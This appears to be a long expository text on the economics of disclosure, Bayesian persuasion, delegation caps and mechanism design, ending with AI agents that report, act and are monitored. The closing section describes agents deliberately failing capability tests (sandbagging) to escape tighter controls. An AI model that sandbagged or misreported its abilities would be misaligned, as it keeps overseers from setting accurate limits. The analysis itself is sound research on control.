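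Disclosure must also be free, or nearly so. If proving the number costs the seller the price of 5 apples, sellers with fewer than 10 keep quiet, because silence gets them the price of 5 apples and disclosure would leave them with less. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines this case with Dye's by treating ignorance as an infinite cost of disclosure. The receiver doesn't know what disclosure costs the sender, so silence may mean bad news or an expensive proof. The paper also shows that unravelling can still happen when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common belief. If disastrous values are common enough, silence looks so bad that senders will pay to avoid it. The paper's estimates from managers' earnings forecasts suggest that costs are high on average and vary widely, which would explain why managers publish bad news they would have withheld if the cost were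 fixed.

If forgery is merely expensive, the sender's documents will be inflated like the adviser's claims above, and the receiver has to discount them.

The receiver must also be sceptical. Suppose one buyer in five naively takes silence to mean 50 apples, and the seller can't tell which buyers do this. Sellers with fewer than about 17 apples then keep quiet, even though the other buyers read silence correctly.

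*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses how a sender can hide something even when evidence is free and the receiver is fully sceptical, if the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose students' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a recruiter hires anyone whose expected quality is at least 0.6. The professor proves only that a student is above 0.2. Students above 0.2 have an average quality of 0.6, so the recruiter hires them all, including many it would reject if it knew more. The best students could prove more, but they have no reason to because they already have the job.

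A receiver with limited time also faces a selection problem. In a version of Milgrom's model where the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Similarly, a recruiter who reads three of a candidate's thirty pieces of coursework should assume that the candidate picked the best three.

### What software agents could show each other

Software agents can provide some kinds of evidence that a professor can't, but each kind verifies only some of the steps between the facts and the agent's message.

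| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sensor log | The holder of a certain key signed these readings, and nobody has changed them since | Whether the sensor was accurate, and whether the owner has other logs |
| Cryptographic commitment | The value the sender reveals now is the one it fixed earlier | Whether that value was ever true |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated property holds for data that the sender keeps secret | Whether the data describe the world correctly |
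| Attestation from secure hardware | A particular program is running unaltered in a protected part of a chip | Whether the program's inputs are true, and whether the hardware has a flaw |
| Conditional disclosure | Private information gets out only if a stated condition holds | Whether the information is true |

A commitment in this table is narrower than what economists usually mean by the term, which is commitment to a reporting rule. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a two-step scheme in which the sender fixes a hidden value and later reveals it, without being able to change it in between. This stops an agent from changing its story after hearing the other side, but the agent can commit to a false value as easily as to a true one.

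Cryptography protects data only after they enter the system. A professor can put a valid signature on a false grade, so the receiver still needs a reason to trust the source of the observation, such as a sensor the sender doesn't control.

Technical measures can do more to expose withheld information. Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect withholding, and if log entries are numbered and each is linked to the one before, a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. The sender then can't pretend that a reading never existed, provided the receiver knows that this is the only log. A sender can also withhold the age of a reading. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), only the sender knows how old its observation is. Any positive cost of certifying the age rules out full disclosure, and senders whose observations are stale enough don't certify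 their age.

An agent might also show its source code, which a human sender can't do. This could establish how the agent turns observations into messages, if the other side can confirm that the agent is running that code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that schemes requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. Having a neural network's full code and weights also doesn't make its behaviour easy to predict.

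Conditional disclosure helps when a sender fears what the receiver will do with a true report. An inventor has to explain an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the explanation may use the idea without paying. Stephenson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that both sides send software agents to negotiate inside secure hardware. The hardware releases the agreement if the agents reach one and otherwise deletes everything, so the inventor's agent can safely disclose the whole idea.

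This works only if the agents believe in the protection. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether they do by having ten language models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). The average score was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected setting and 0.45 when it merely claimed that the hardware was secure. Adding a successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

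All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. After a successful one, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53. The attestations were simulated, disclosure is an indirect measure of trust, and newer models may respond differently. Still, an unsupported claim of security influenced these models more on average than the proof meant to support it. A language model can't inspect the hardware itself, so a forged attestation and a real one may look the same in its prompt unless separate software has checked the proof first.

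## When the sender commits in advance to a rule for reporting

The professor in the letter game does better when letters are honest than when nobody believes them, but has no way to stay honest once a weak student asks for a letter. Suppose the professor could adopt a rule for recommendations before meeting any students, and could not break it afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out which rule a sender in this position should choose. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits, before seeing the state, to how its messages will depend on it. The receiver knows this rule, uses Bayes' rule to form its belief, and then does what is best for itself.

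Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, break the commitment into three parts:

1. The sender chooses its rule before the game starts.
2. It tells the receiver honestly what the rule is.
3. It follows the rule in every state, even when another message would suit it better.

A professor who chose the rule after seeing a weak student would choose one that recommends that student. If the professor could misdescribe the rule, the description would be cheap talk. If the professor could break the rule unnoticed, the recruiter would expect the professor to recommend everybody.

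### The obedience constraint

The sender can simply recommend actions. If two different messages both lead the recruiter to hire, the professor can replace them with a single message, "hire", and the recruiter will still want to hire after hearing it. So the sender only has to consider rules that recommend an action and that the receiver wants to follow. The condition for this is the obedience constraint. For every action a that the sender recommends and every alternative a′,

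sum over all states s of P(s) × φ(a | s) × [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends a in that state, and u is the receiver's payoff. In words, the receiver must do at least as well by following the recommendation as by doing anything else, on average over the states in which it gets that recommendation. It may still do badly in some of them. (For learning agents, Lin and colleagues extended these constraints to messages that don't name an action.)

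In the letter game, let the professor recommend a fraction h of the strong students and a fraction w of the weak ones. The recruiter will follow a recommendation to hire if

h × 1/3 − w × 2/3 ≥ 0, which means that w is at most h/2.

The professor's average payoff is h/3 + 2w/3, so the best rule is to recommend every strong student (h = 1) and half of the weak ones (w = 1/2). The recruiter also follows the advice not to hire, because every student without a recommendation is weak. Out of twelve students, the professor recommends the four strong ones and four of the eight weak ones, and the recruiter hires everyone recommended. The professor's average payoff is 2/3 and the recruiter's is 0.

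The recruiter hires only if its belief is at least 1/2, and its beliefs must average to 1/3, so no rule can make it hire more than two-thirds of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same structure. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, but the judge convicts 60% of them, even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

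After a recommendation, the recruiter is indifferent between hiring and not hiring, and the solution assumes that it hires. A cautious professor would recommend slightly fewer than half of the weak students. If the professor recommends 45% of them, the professor gets 0.63 and the recruiter gets 0.03.

### Credible, but only as honest as the sender wants

Commitment makes the letters credible, but it doesn't make them fully honest. If a recommendation literally means "this student is strong", half of the recommendations are false. They still carry information, but the recruiter gains nothing from them, because ignoring them would also give the recruiter 0. Compared with honest letters, the professor gains 1/3 and the recruiter loses 1/3.

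If the biased adviser could commit to a reporting rule, it would do best to promise to report the exact state, however large its bias. A receiver who knows the rule isn't fooled on average, so no rule can raise the average action.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general test based on the curve of the sender's expected payoff plotted against the receiver's belief. If the curve is convex (bending upwards), the sender should reveal everything, as the adviser does. If it is concave (bending downwards), the sender should reveal nothing. The professor's payoff is neither, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the belief reaches 1/2, and the best rule reveals only part of the truth. Since a sender who commits to a rule may still withhold some or all of the truth, the receiver should ask which rule the sender has chosen.

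### What could hold the sender to its rule

Sometimes an institution commits the sender to a reporting rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention US law, which requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals, which accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds the example of schools whose grading policies are public.

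Verifiable evidence can replace the promise to report truthfully. Suppose the professor publicly chooses an exam that all the strong students and half of the weak ones will pass, and nobody can forge a pass. The professor can hide results, but the recruiter will treat a missing result as a fail, so the outcome is the same as under the best rule.

Where no institution binds the sender, economists often appeal to reputation. The argument requires all of the following:

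- The sender expects to deal with many more receivers, and values their trust more than the gain from one lie.
- Receivers eventually find out the state, for example by seeing how well a new employee works.
- Later receivers can see what the sender told earlier ones and how it turned out.
- They can tell from this record whether the sender kept to its rule.
- They stop listening to a sender who broke it, and the sender knows that they will.

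If all of this holds, a professor who recommends too many weak students will lose more future hires than the extra recommendations gain. Lin and colleagues object that receivers may have no system for sharing what they learned, in which case the professor can announce a respectable rule and follow an exploitative one. A firm that has hired a weak graduate also has little reason to warn its competitors.

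Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a public score that overstates a seller's honesty because it counts only detected lies. The seller gains from managing its score only if buyers take the score at face value instead of correcting for undetected lies.

Random rules are also hard to check. One weak employee doesn't show that the professor broke the rule, because the rule lets the professor recommend some weak students. If a recruiter hires 20 recommended students, about 10 will be weak if the professor follows the rule and about 13 if the professor recommends everybody. But even a professor who follows the rule would produce 13 or more weak hires about one time in eight. With 100 hires, the expected numbers are about 50 and 67, and a difference that large is much less likely to be due to chance.

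A complete and accurate public record still doesn't solve the professor's problem. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a seller who faces a series of one-time customers, with the same odds and payoffs as in the letter game. The seller averages 2/3 with commitment, but at most 1/3 in the reputation equilibria they work out, which is no more than it would get from complete honesty. When the product is bad, the seller must be indifferent between lying and not lying, or it would always lie. Each lie must therefore lead to a later loss of 1, as customers ignore the seller for a while, which cancels the gain from the sale. If customers' reviews are right only nine times in ten, honest sellers also get bad reviews, and the average falls to about 0.30.

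A patient sender with an ordinary public record can do as well as with commitment only if the record is perfect and the best rule involves no randomness. The adviser's rule of reporting the exact state involves no randomness, so reputation is a better substitute for commitment in the adviser's case than in the professor's.

Showing receivers less information can help. Best and Quigley describe a rating service that tests a seller's record after long periods and publishes only "good" or "bad". Customers don't know when the next test is due, so they respond to the seller's average behaviour. The seller's payoff can then come arbitrarily close to 2/3.

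Simple totals may also be enough to hold a sender to its rule. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) assumes that receivers notice a deviation only if it changes how often each message is sent. A professor who has promised to recommend two-thirds of the students could secretly swap a strong student for a weak one, but has no reason to, because both hires are worth the same to the professor. Some evidence suggests that totals matter in practice. In 2002, a self-regulatory body for US securities dealers made brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. According to research that Best and Quigley cite, "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and share prices responded more strongly to them.

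### Refusing to act until the sender reveals more

Lin and colleagues point out that a recruiter who deals with the same professor for years can refuse to hire anybody, even when the obedience constraint holds, to push the professor to be more honest later. The recruiter earns nothing under the professor's best rule, so it loses nothing by refusing, while the professor loses 2/3 per student.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues therefore treat long-term persuasion as bargaining over the reporting rule. Both sides can calculate what any rule is worth to them, so announcing a rule amounts to proposing how to divide the gains. If the professor recommends all the strong students and a fraction w of the weak ones, with w at most 1/2, the payoffs are

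professor: (1 + 2w)/3

recruiter: (1 − 2w)/3

The two payoffs always add up to 2/3, because each weak student hired raises the professor's payoff by 1 and lowers the recruiter's by 1. If the recruiter ignores the letters, both get 0. Ordinary Bayesian persuasion is like an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. The professor proposes w = 1/2 and the recruiter accepts.

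So the professor has two separate advantages, knowing the state and making the first offer. Suppose instead that the recruiter moves first and announces that it will follow letters only if the reporting rule gives the recruiter at least as much as the professor. The professor's best reply is w = 0, which is complete honesty and gives each side 1/3, so the professor no longer gets the whole gain despite still knowing more than the recruiter. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, leads to the same rule.

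This depends on whether the professor believes the recruiter's threat to refuse. If the professor offers w = 0.45, refusing leaves the recruiter slightly worse off than accepting. If both know which round is the last, the recruiter will accept any worthwhile offer in that round, and by the same reasoning in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The recruiter therefore needs either an uncertain end date or some way to commit itself to refusing. It also needs to know what the professor wants.

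Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested the bargaining account with language models told to act as rational, self-interested players. They wrote 87 versions of bargaining and persuasion games and first gave five models the 62 with known solutions. The answers from two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated strongly with those solutions (0.89 and 0.85). The other three had correlations between 0.28 and 0.49, so the researchers dropped those models. They then used the two reasoning models on long-term persuasion, where theory offers no agreed solution. The results correlated with the predictions of bargaining theory at 0.94 and 0.93.

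Taking turns made the outcome fairer, but less reliably than the correlations suggest. When o3 played both sides and the same side always made the offer, the proposer got 0.66, almost the maximum. When the sides took turns, the side that made the final offer was predicted to get 1/3, but it averaged 0.49 in persuasion and 0.40 in plain bargaining. The spread of the persuasion results would fit about half the runs ending in equal shares and the other half with the proposer taking everything. The models were also told to be rational, so their play is weak evidence about whether a real receiver would turn down a profitable offer.

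### Learning how honest to be

Sreenivas and Larson leave the first offer with the sender and ask whether learning agents find the predicted rule. Their sender commits to a single number p. With probability p it recommends what is best for the receiver, and otherwise it recommends what is best for itself. The receiver will follow this advice if it does at least as well as it would alone, so the lowest acceptable level of honesty is

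p_min = (U₀ − V_RS) / (V_RR − V_RS)

U₀ is what the receiver earns without the sender, V_RR is what it earns if all the advice serves its own interests, and V_RS is what it earns if all the advice serves the sender's. If the formula gives a number below 0, the sender doesn't need to be honest at all. In the letter game U₀ is 0, V_RR is 1/3 and V_RS is −1/3, so p_min is 1/2, the same rule as before. A receiver that earns more without the sender gets more honest advice. For example, if the recruiter had its own screening test that earned it 1/6 per student, p_min would rise to 3/4.

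In the letter experiment, both agents were bandit learners, which try options from a fixed set and shift towards those that have given the highest rewards. The professor chose from 63 rules and kept each choice for 50 interactions. The recruiter saw the rule along with each letter. After 200,000 interactions in each of 100 trials, the professor had settled mainly on two rules. One was to recommend all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones. The other reversed the signals, so that a missing recommendation meant "hire".

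Average rewards were about 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter, compared with 0.63 and 0.03 if both had played the 45% rule perfectly. Continued exploration probably explains much of the gap. The learners probably preferred 45% to 50% because at 50% the recruiter gains nothing by hiring. The experiment supports the theory's prediction about which rule a committed sender will choose. It can't show that commitment emerges from learning, because the software announced and enforced the true rule.

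The second experiment took place on a 10-by-10 grid containing an apple and a diamond, each of which reappeared elsewhere when collected. The receiver moved around the grid and was rewarded only for apples. It saw either about 10% or about 50% of the grid, while the sender saw all of it and recommended moves. The sender's reward ranged from counting only apples, through counting both objects equally, to counting only diamonds. In the most extreme case, the sender lost reward for every apple.

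With poor vision, the receiver scored −20.8 without advice. Its score without payments was about 21 points lower than the number of apples it collected. The sender usually gave purely self-interested advice, but the receiver still did better with that advice than without it. With good vision, the receiver scored 11.7 without advice, and the sender gave more honest advice unless it cared only about diamonds or wanted to avoid apples.

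The formula doesn't fully explain this. When the sender valued both objects equally, the receiver with poor vision scored 33.2 with mostly self-interested advice, far more than the 11.7 it could earn alone with good vision. By the formula, then, the sender should not have needed to be honest with a receiver with good vision either. But the formula compares always following the advice with never having it, while the receiver in the experiment could decide at each step whether to follow it. With good vision, it could probably ignore bad advice whenever it saw an apple nearby.

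### Selling the advice

Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender charge for its advice through a linear contract. Along with its rule, the sender names a share c of the receiver's reward. The receiver can accept or go without advice. If it accepts, the sender gains from the receiver's success and has a reason to be more honest. Full honesty becomes the sender's best choice when c is above

ĉ = (V_SS − V_SR) / (V_RR − V_RS)

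Before any payment, the sender earns V_SS when all the advice serves the sender and V_SR when it all serves the receiver. The threshold is therefore what the sender loses by being fully honest, divided by what the receiver gains. If the sender loses half as much as the receiver gains, the receiver has to hand over more than half of its reward to get full honesty.

In the letter game ĉ is 1, because when a weak student is not hired, the professor loses exactly as much as the recruiter gains. No share below 100% makes full honesty strictly better for the professor. In the experiment, contracts barely changed the professor's reward, from 0.54 to 0.55, and lowered the recruiter's from 0.06 to 0.02.

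Contracts made much more difference on the grid. These are average scores per episode for three kinds of sender:

| What the sender wants | Receiver's vision | Free advice: receiver, sender | Paid advice: receiver, sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only apples | Poor | 53.7, 53.7 | 6.3, 78.5 |
| Both equally | Poor | 33.2, 49.5 | 5.5, 69.3 |
| Only diamonds | Poor | −6.3, 47.7 | −3.4, 34.8 |
| Only apples | Good | 53.7, 53.7 | 20.1, 81.0 |
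| Both equally | Good | 46.6, 32.2 | 20.8, 56.7 |
| Only diamonds | Good | 35.3, −3.4 | 20.2, 6.5 |

When interests were fairly close, the sender offered useful advice but took at least 80% of the reward from a receiver with poor vision and about 60% from one with good vision. When the sender valued both objects equally and the receiver had poor vision, the advice improved and the receiver collected 59 apples instead of 53, but the receiver ended up much worse off after giving the sender its share of the reward. The sender who wanted only apples would have given perfect advice without taking any reward, so the contract could not make its advice more honest and only moved reward from the receiver to the sender.

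The receiver accepted exploitative contracts because its only alternative was to act alone. When Sreenivas and Larson gave it a better way of searching for apples, it rejected such contracts more often. This raised the amount it kept from 6.3 to 24.9 when it had poor vision and the sender wanted only apples.

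## When the receiver commits in advance to how it will use reports

The receiver can also make a promise. In cheap talk, the biased adviser hides the exact state because the receiver would use it to choose an action the adviser thinks is too low. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.5, the adviser wants an action of 0.62, but a receiver who knew the state would choose 0.5. If the receiver instead commits to adding 0.12 to the adviser's report, an adviser who sees 0.5 gets the action it wants by reporting 0.5 and has no reason to exaggerate. The receiver's action is then always 0.12 too high, a loss of 0.0144, but its average loss under the best cheap-talk message is 0.035. The receiver therefore gains by giving up the freedom to choose its own best action after hearing the report.

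Economists use the term "mechanism" for a rule, fixed in advance, that turns reports into actions. A mechanism is incentive compatible if the sender does best by reporting truthfully. Mechanisms often include payments, but the ones here do not.

### The revelation principle

A receiver could ask for a number, a grade, a choice from a menu or answers to several rounds of questions, and it could respond to each in many ways. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search through all of these. Krishna and Morgan (2004) state it in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* for a receiver that can fully commit. In a direct mechanism, the receiver simply asks the sender for its private information. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with a truthful equilibrium that produces the same outcome in every state.

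The proof is short. Suppose that in the original mechanism the sender sends message m(s) in state s, and the receiver responds to a message m with the action g(m). In the new mechanism, the sender reports a state r and the receiver takes the action g(m(r)). A truthful sender gets g(m(s)), as before. A sender who reports some other state r gets g(m(r)), but it could have had that action in the original mechanism by sending the message meant for state r, and it did not want to. So it can't gain by lying now. In effect, the new rule does the strategic reporting on the sender's behalf. (If the original equilibrium involved chance, the same argument works with lotteries over actions.)

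For example, in the best cheap-talk equilibrium at b = 0.12, the adviser says "low" for states below 0.26 and "high" otherwise. The receiver could get the same outcome by asking for the exact state and committing to choose 0.13 after any report below 0.26 and 0.63 after any other. An adviser who sees 0.2 has no reason to misreport it, because any other report leads either to the same action or to 0.63, which the adviser likes less.

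This example also shows that truthful reporting may not help the receiver much. Every report is now exact and true, but the receiver's average loss is still 0.035 because it has committed to ignoring most of what it hears. If it committed to choosing 0.5 whatever the report said, the sender would also have no reason to lie, and the average loss would be 0.083. The revelation principle narrows the set of rules the receiver has to compare, but even the best of them may be poor. The principle also guarantees only that truth-telling is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, which may have other equilibria in which the sender lies.

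### What the proof needs

The receiver must be unable to abandon the rule. In the example, a receiver who hears an honest report of 0.2 would rather choose 0.2 than 0.13. If it is free to do so, the adviser will foresee this and stop reporting the exact state. Krishna and Morgan say that without full commitment the truth-telling half of the principle does not hold in general, a problem that Bester and Strausz analysed in 2001. Doval and Skreta offer a replacement for the principle in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018). Their mechanisms specify how much the designer will learn as well as what it will do, and the designer's later choices must be best for it given what it has learned. A receiver who can't commit to a rule may do better by arranging not to learn the exact state, as with the mediator who hides the sender's report.

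The revelation principle also requires that reports affect the adviser's payoff only through the receiver's action. Suppose the adviser has a bias of 0.1 and overstating the state by e lowers its payoff by e². If the receiver commits to subtracting 0.1 from each report, the adviser overstates by 0.1 and the action equals the state (leaving aside the ends of the scale). To get the same result from honest reports, the receiver would have to commit to an action equal to the reported state. The adviser would then overstate by 0.05, because a small lie barely lowers its payoff directly and gets it a better action. So the receiver can match the action to the state only if reports are inflated. *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action* (2020) credits Kephart and Conitzer with the general point that the principle can fail when lying lowers the sender's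 payoff and telling the truth does not.

Third, the receiver must know the type space, the list of everything the sender might privately know that affects how it reports. Otherwise the receiver can't work out what to do on the sender's behalf. If the adviser's bias is also private, the adviser has to report both the bias and the state in the direct mechanism. Epstein and Peters pointed out that the principle can fail when several designers compete, because a sender who deals with several receivers also knows what the others have offered, and a report of the state alone leaves this out.

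Finally, the simple version assumes that the sender takes no action after reporting. A sender who also takes actions the receiver can't see might lie and then choose the action that lets it benefit from the lie. The mechanism then has to recommend an action too, and following the recommendation has to be in the sender's interest. This matters for AI agents, which usually do more than report.

### Letting the adviser choose, up to a cap

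Promising to add 0.12 to every report amounts to letting the adviser choose the action. Holmström, who posed this problem of delegation in 1977, later described delegating authority as asking for information and "promising to act on the information in a particular way". *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that without payments that depend on the report, the receiver only has to decide which actions to permit. The sender then picks its favourite of those.

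In the uniform-quadratic example, the adviser always wants a higher action than the receiver does, so it makes sense to forbid the highest ones. Suppose the receiver permits every action up to a cap c. An adviser who sees s chooses s + b if the cap allows it, and c otherwise. The receiver loses b² in each state below c − b, and (c − s)² in each state above it. Averaging over all states gives

loss = b² × (c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

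If the cap rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when 1 − c = b. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, and substituting this back gives

loss = b² − (4/3)b³

The cap binds when the state is above 1 − 2b. Those states average 1 − b, so the cap is also the action the receiver would choose if it knew only that the state was in that range. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the same condition for other distributions of the state.

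With b = 0.12, the cap is 0.88 and the receiver's average loss is about 0.012, compared with 0.035 under cheap talk and 0.083 with no information. The adviser's average loss falls further, from 0.050 under cheap talk to 0.005, because it gets its favourite action in 76% of states.

The table compares the receiver's average loss under three arrangements. The figures for a mediator, who can only recommend an action, come from a formula in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009).

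| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with the best mediator | Loss with the best single message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the cap removes nearly all of the loss. At a bias of 1/4, where a single message conveys nothing, the cap still halves the loss. When the bias is 1/2 or more, the receiver does best to ignore the adviser and choose 0.5.

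The adviser reveals the exact state below the cap only because the receiver has given up correcting for the bias there. If the receiver promised to add 0.06 instead of 0.12, the adviser would overstate the state by 0.06 and get the same action as before. Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that no rule without randomness beats the cap in this example. Goltsman and colleagues proved that random rules don't beat it either, which is less obvious because randomness does help a mediator. Suppose the receiver lowers the average action by a small amount δ in all states below t. It gains (2b − δ) × δt. But to stop advisers in those states from claiming higher ones, it has to make the actions riskier in every state above t. The added risk reduces the receiver's payoff by at least (2 − t) × δt, which is more than it gains whenever b is at most 1/2.

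Delegation also works well when the receiver doesn't know the adviser's bias. Suppose half of all advisers are unbiased and half have a bias of 0.1. Under cheap talk, even the unbiased ones can't communicate precisely. If the receiver instead lets the adviser choose any action, the unbiased ones choose exactly what the receiver wants and the biased ones cause a loss of 0.01, so the average loss is 0.005 even without a cap.

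### Where a simple cap is the wrong rule

The cap of 1 − b is best when all states are equally likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example where another rule does better. In the terms used here, the bias is 0.1 and the state is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If the receiver permits only the actions 0.4 and 0.9, the adviser always chooses the one that matches the state. Even when the state is 0.4 and the adviser wants 0.5, 0.4 is closer than 0.9. Any cap high enough to permit 0.9 also permits 0.5, which the adviser would choose when the state is 0.4, so the best cap leaves an average loss of 0.005.

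A receiver who knows only the average state can protect itself against the worst case by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the adviser chooses. Jia proves that this protects it better than any fixed cap. If the receiver knows nothing about how likely the states are, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that the best random rule offers a fixed default action, sometimes along with a range of higher actions with random limits. When the range is offered, a gap separates it from the default, so an adviser who wants an action slightly above the default can't choose it.

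A gap in the allowed actions can also encourage the sender to learn the state. Ball and Gao study a sender who has to make a hidden effort to do so. An uninformed sender with a bias of 0.12 would choose 0.62, the average state plus its bias. If the receiver forbids actions close to 0.62, being uninformed is worse for the sender, so it works harder to learn the state. Depending on how burdensome that effort is, the receiver may even prefer a slightly biased sender to an unbiased one. An uninformed unbiased sender would choose 0.5, which is also the receiver's own best guess, so forbidding actions near 0.5 hurts the receiver more than forbidding actions near 0.62.

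For the letter of recommendation, delegation achieves nothing. If the recruiter lets the professor decide, the professor has every student hired and the recruiter loses 1/3 on average. More complicated rules don't help. Suppose the recruiter commits to hiring with some probability that depends on the report. The professor will send the report with the highest probability for every student, so strong and weak students have the same chance h of a job. The recruiter then gets −h/3 on average and does best to set h to zero. The adviser's choice from the permitted actions reveals something about the state, but the professor always makes the same choice. (The recruiter can still do something with several students at once, for example by limiting how many the professor may recommend.)

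If the professor can prove which students are strong, the recruiter doesn't need to commit to anything, because hiring only the students with proof is already the best response. More generally, Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows that when the sender has finitely many strategies, the receiver gains nothing from commitment if, roughly, small changes to its best rule never make its payoff jump. Hancart also gives an example with evidence where commitment does help. The receiver commits to respond moderately if the sender proves bad news, and to choose randomly between the sender's favourite and least favourite actions if the sender offers no proof. This persuades a sender with bad news to prove it, but the receiver would then rather respond harshly. Without commitment, the receiver in this example can do no better than ignore all messages.

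### The temptation to take the promise back

The receiver under the cap has the same problem. Once the adviser has asked for 0.62, the receiver knows that the state is 0.5 and can gain 0.0144 by choosing 0.5 instead. Above the cap, the receiver has no reason to deviate because it is already taking its preferred action given what it knows. So it can never gain more than b² by breaking its commitment.

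Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, ask whether concern for the future is enough. In their model, one receiver deals with a new sender in each period, and every sender knows the whole history. If the receiver ever breaks its promise, later senders go back to the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Let δ be the weight that the receiver puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. It keeps its promise if

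b² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (loss under cheap talk − loss with the cap)

With b = 0.12, the right-hand side is δ/(1 − δ) × 0.023, so δ has to be at least about 0.38, which is not demanding. The minimum rises to 0.6 when b is 0.25 and to about 0.95 when b is 0.4. A larger bias makes the receiver more tempted to break the promise, and at these larger biases the receiver also has less to lose by breaking it.

This reputation is easier to maintain than the professor's because the cap involves no randomness, so anyone who sees both the report and the action can tell immediately whether the receiver kept its commitment.

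A less patient receiver can still make a smaller promise. Suppose later senders will trust it to choose an action up to q above the one it would like best, but no higher. If q is less than b, exact reporting is impossible and the receiver offers a short menu of actions. The sender then in effect reports an interval, as in cheap talk, but each interval needs to be only 4(b − q) longer than the one before, instead of 4b. With b = 0.12 and q = 0.06, this allows three intervals of about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.57. If the receiver chooses the action 0.06 above the midpoint of each interval, its average loss is about 0.022, roughly halfway between the losses under cheap talk and the full cap.

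### How a software agent could bind itself

A company's managers can usually overrule a decision they have delegated. Software offers some firmer ways to commit.

The simplest way to commit is to give the adviser control of the action. If the adviser has an account with a spending limit of 0.88, it can spend any amount up to the limit. The receiver learns the amount only after the money has gone, so it has no report to exploit. This fails if the receiver can cancel the payment afterwards.

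An intermediary can also hold the receiver to its rule, but only if the intermediary controls the action. Goltsman and colleagues compare an arbitrator, whose decision binds the receiver, with a mediator, who only advises. The arbitrator can enforce the cap, whereas at b = 0.12 the mediator barely improves on direct communication.

A receiver could also commit by publishing its code. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, reviews earlier work on players who commit to programs that read each other's code, and on players who learn about each other through simulation. The receiver's program could take the report, add 0.12, apply the cap and carry out the result. The adviser would need to know that this program controls the action and that the receiver can't replace it halfway through. It would also want to know where else the report goes, because a receiver who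 keeps its promise about today's budget could still use the exact state against the adviser in tomorrow's negotiation, unless the program deletes the report or keeps it secret.

### AI agents that report, act and are monitored

An AI agent that manages a budget or writes software takes actions as well as giving advice. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model a designer who doesn't know such an agent's type, which covers the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs and how well it can observe the state. The designer can test the agent before deploying it, which limits how the agent can lie. The agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test beyond its ability.

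The revelation principle still holds under this restriction because a more capable agent can send every message that a less capable one can, so any lie available in the direct mechanism was already available in the original one. But the designer now has to rule out double deviations, in which the agent misreports its type and then disobeys the recommendation it gets.

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to an agent that has the biased adviser's payoffs and whose permitted actions depend on its test results. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability, and less capable agents can't fake it. The designer then does as well as if it knew each agent's type. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer wants to restrict them more tightly, and they would deliberately do worse on the tests to avoid this.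 The designer then can't do better than setting the same limits for every agent, and it gains nothing by asking for reports. So before relying on such tests, a designer needs some idea of whether more capable agents are more or less biased.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026; revised October 2026) extends the principle to agents that work for the same designer over many periods. Each period runs as follows.

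1. The agent learns its current type and reports it, or reports another type that it can pass for.
2. The mechanism authorises a set of actions and recommends one for each thing the agent might observe next.
3. The agent receives a further private signal and takes any authorised action it is capable of. The designer may not see which one.
4. A public outcome follows, perhaps with a reward, and goes into the record that determines how the mechanism treats the agent later.

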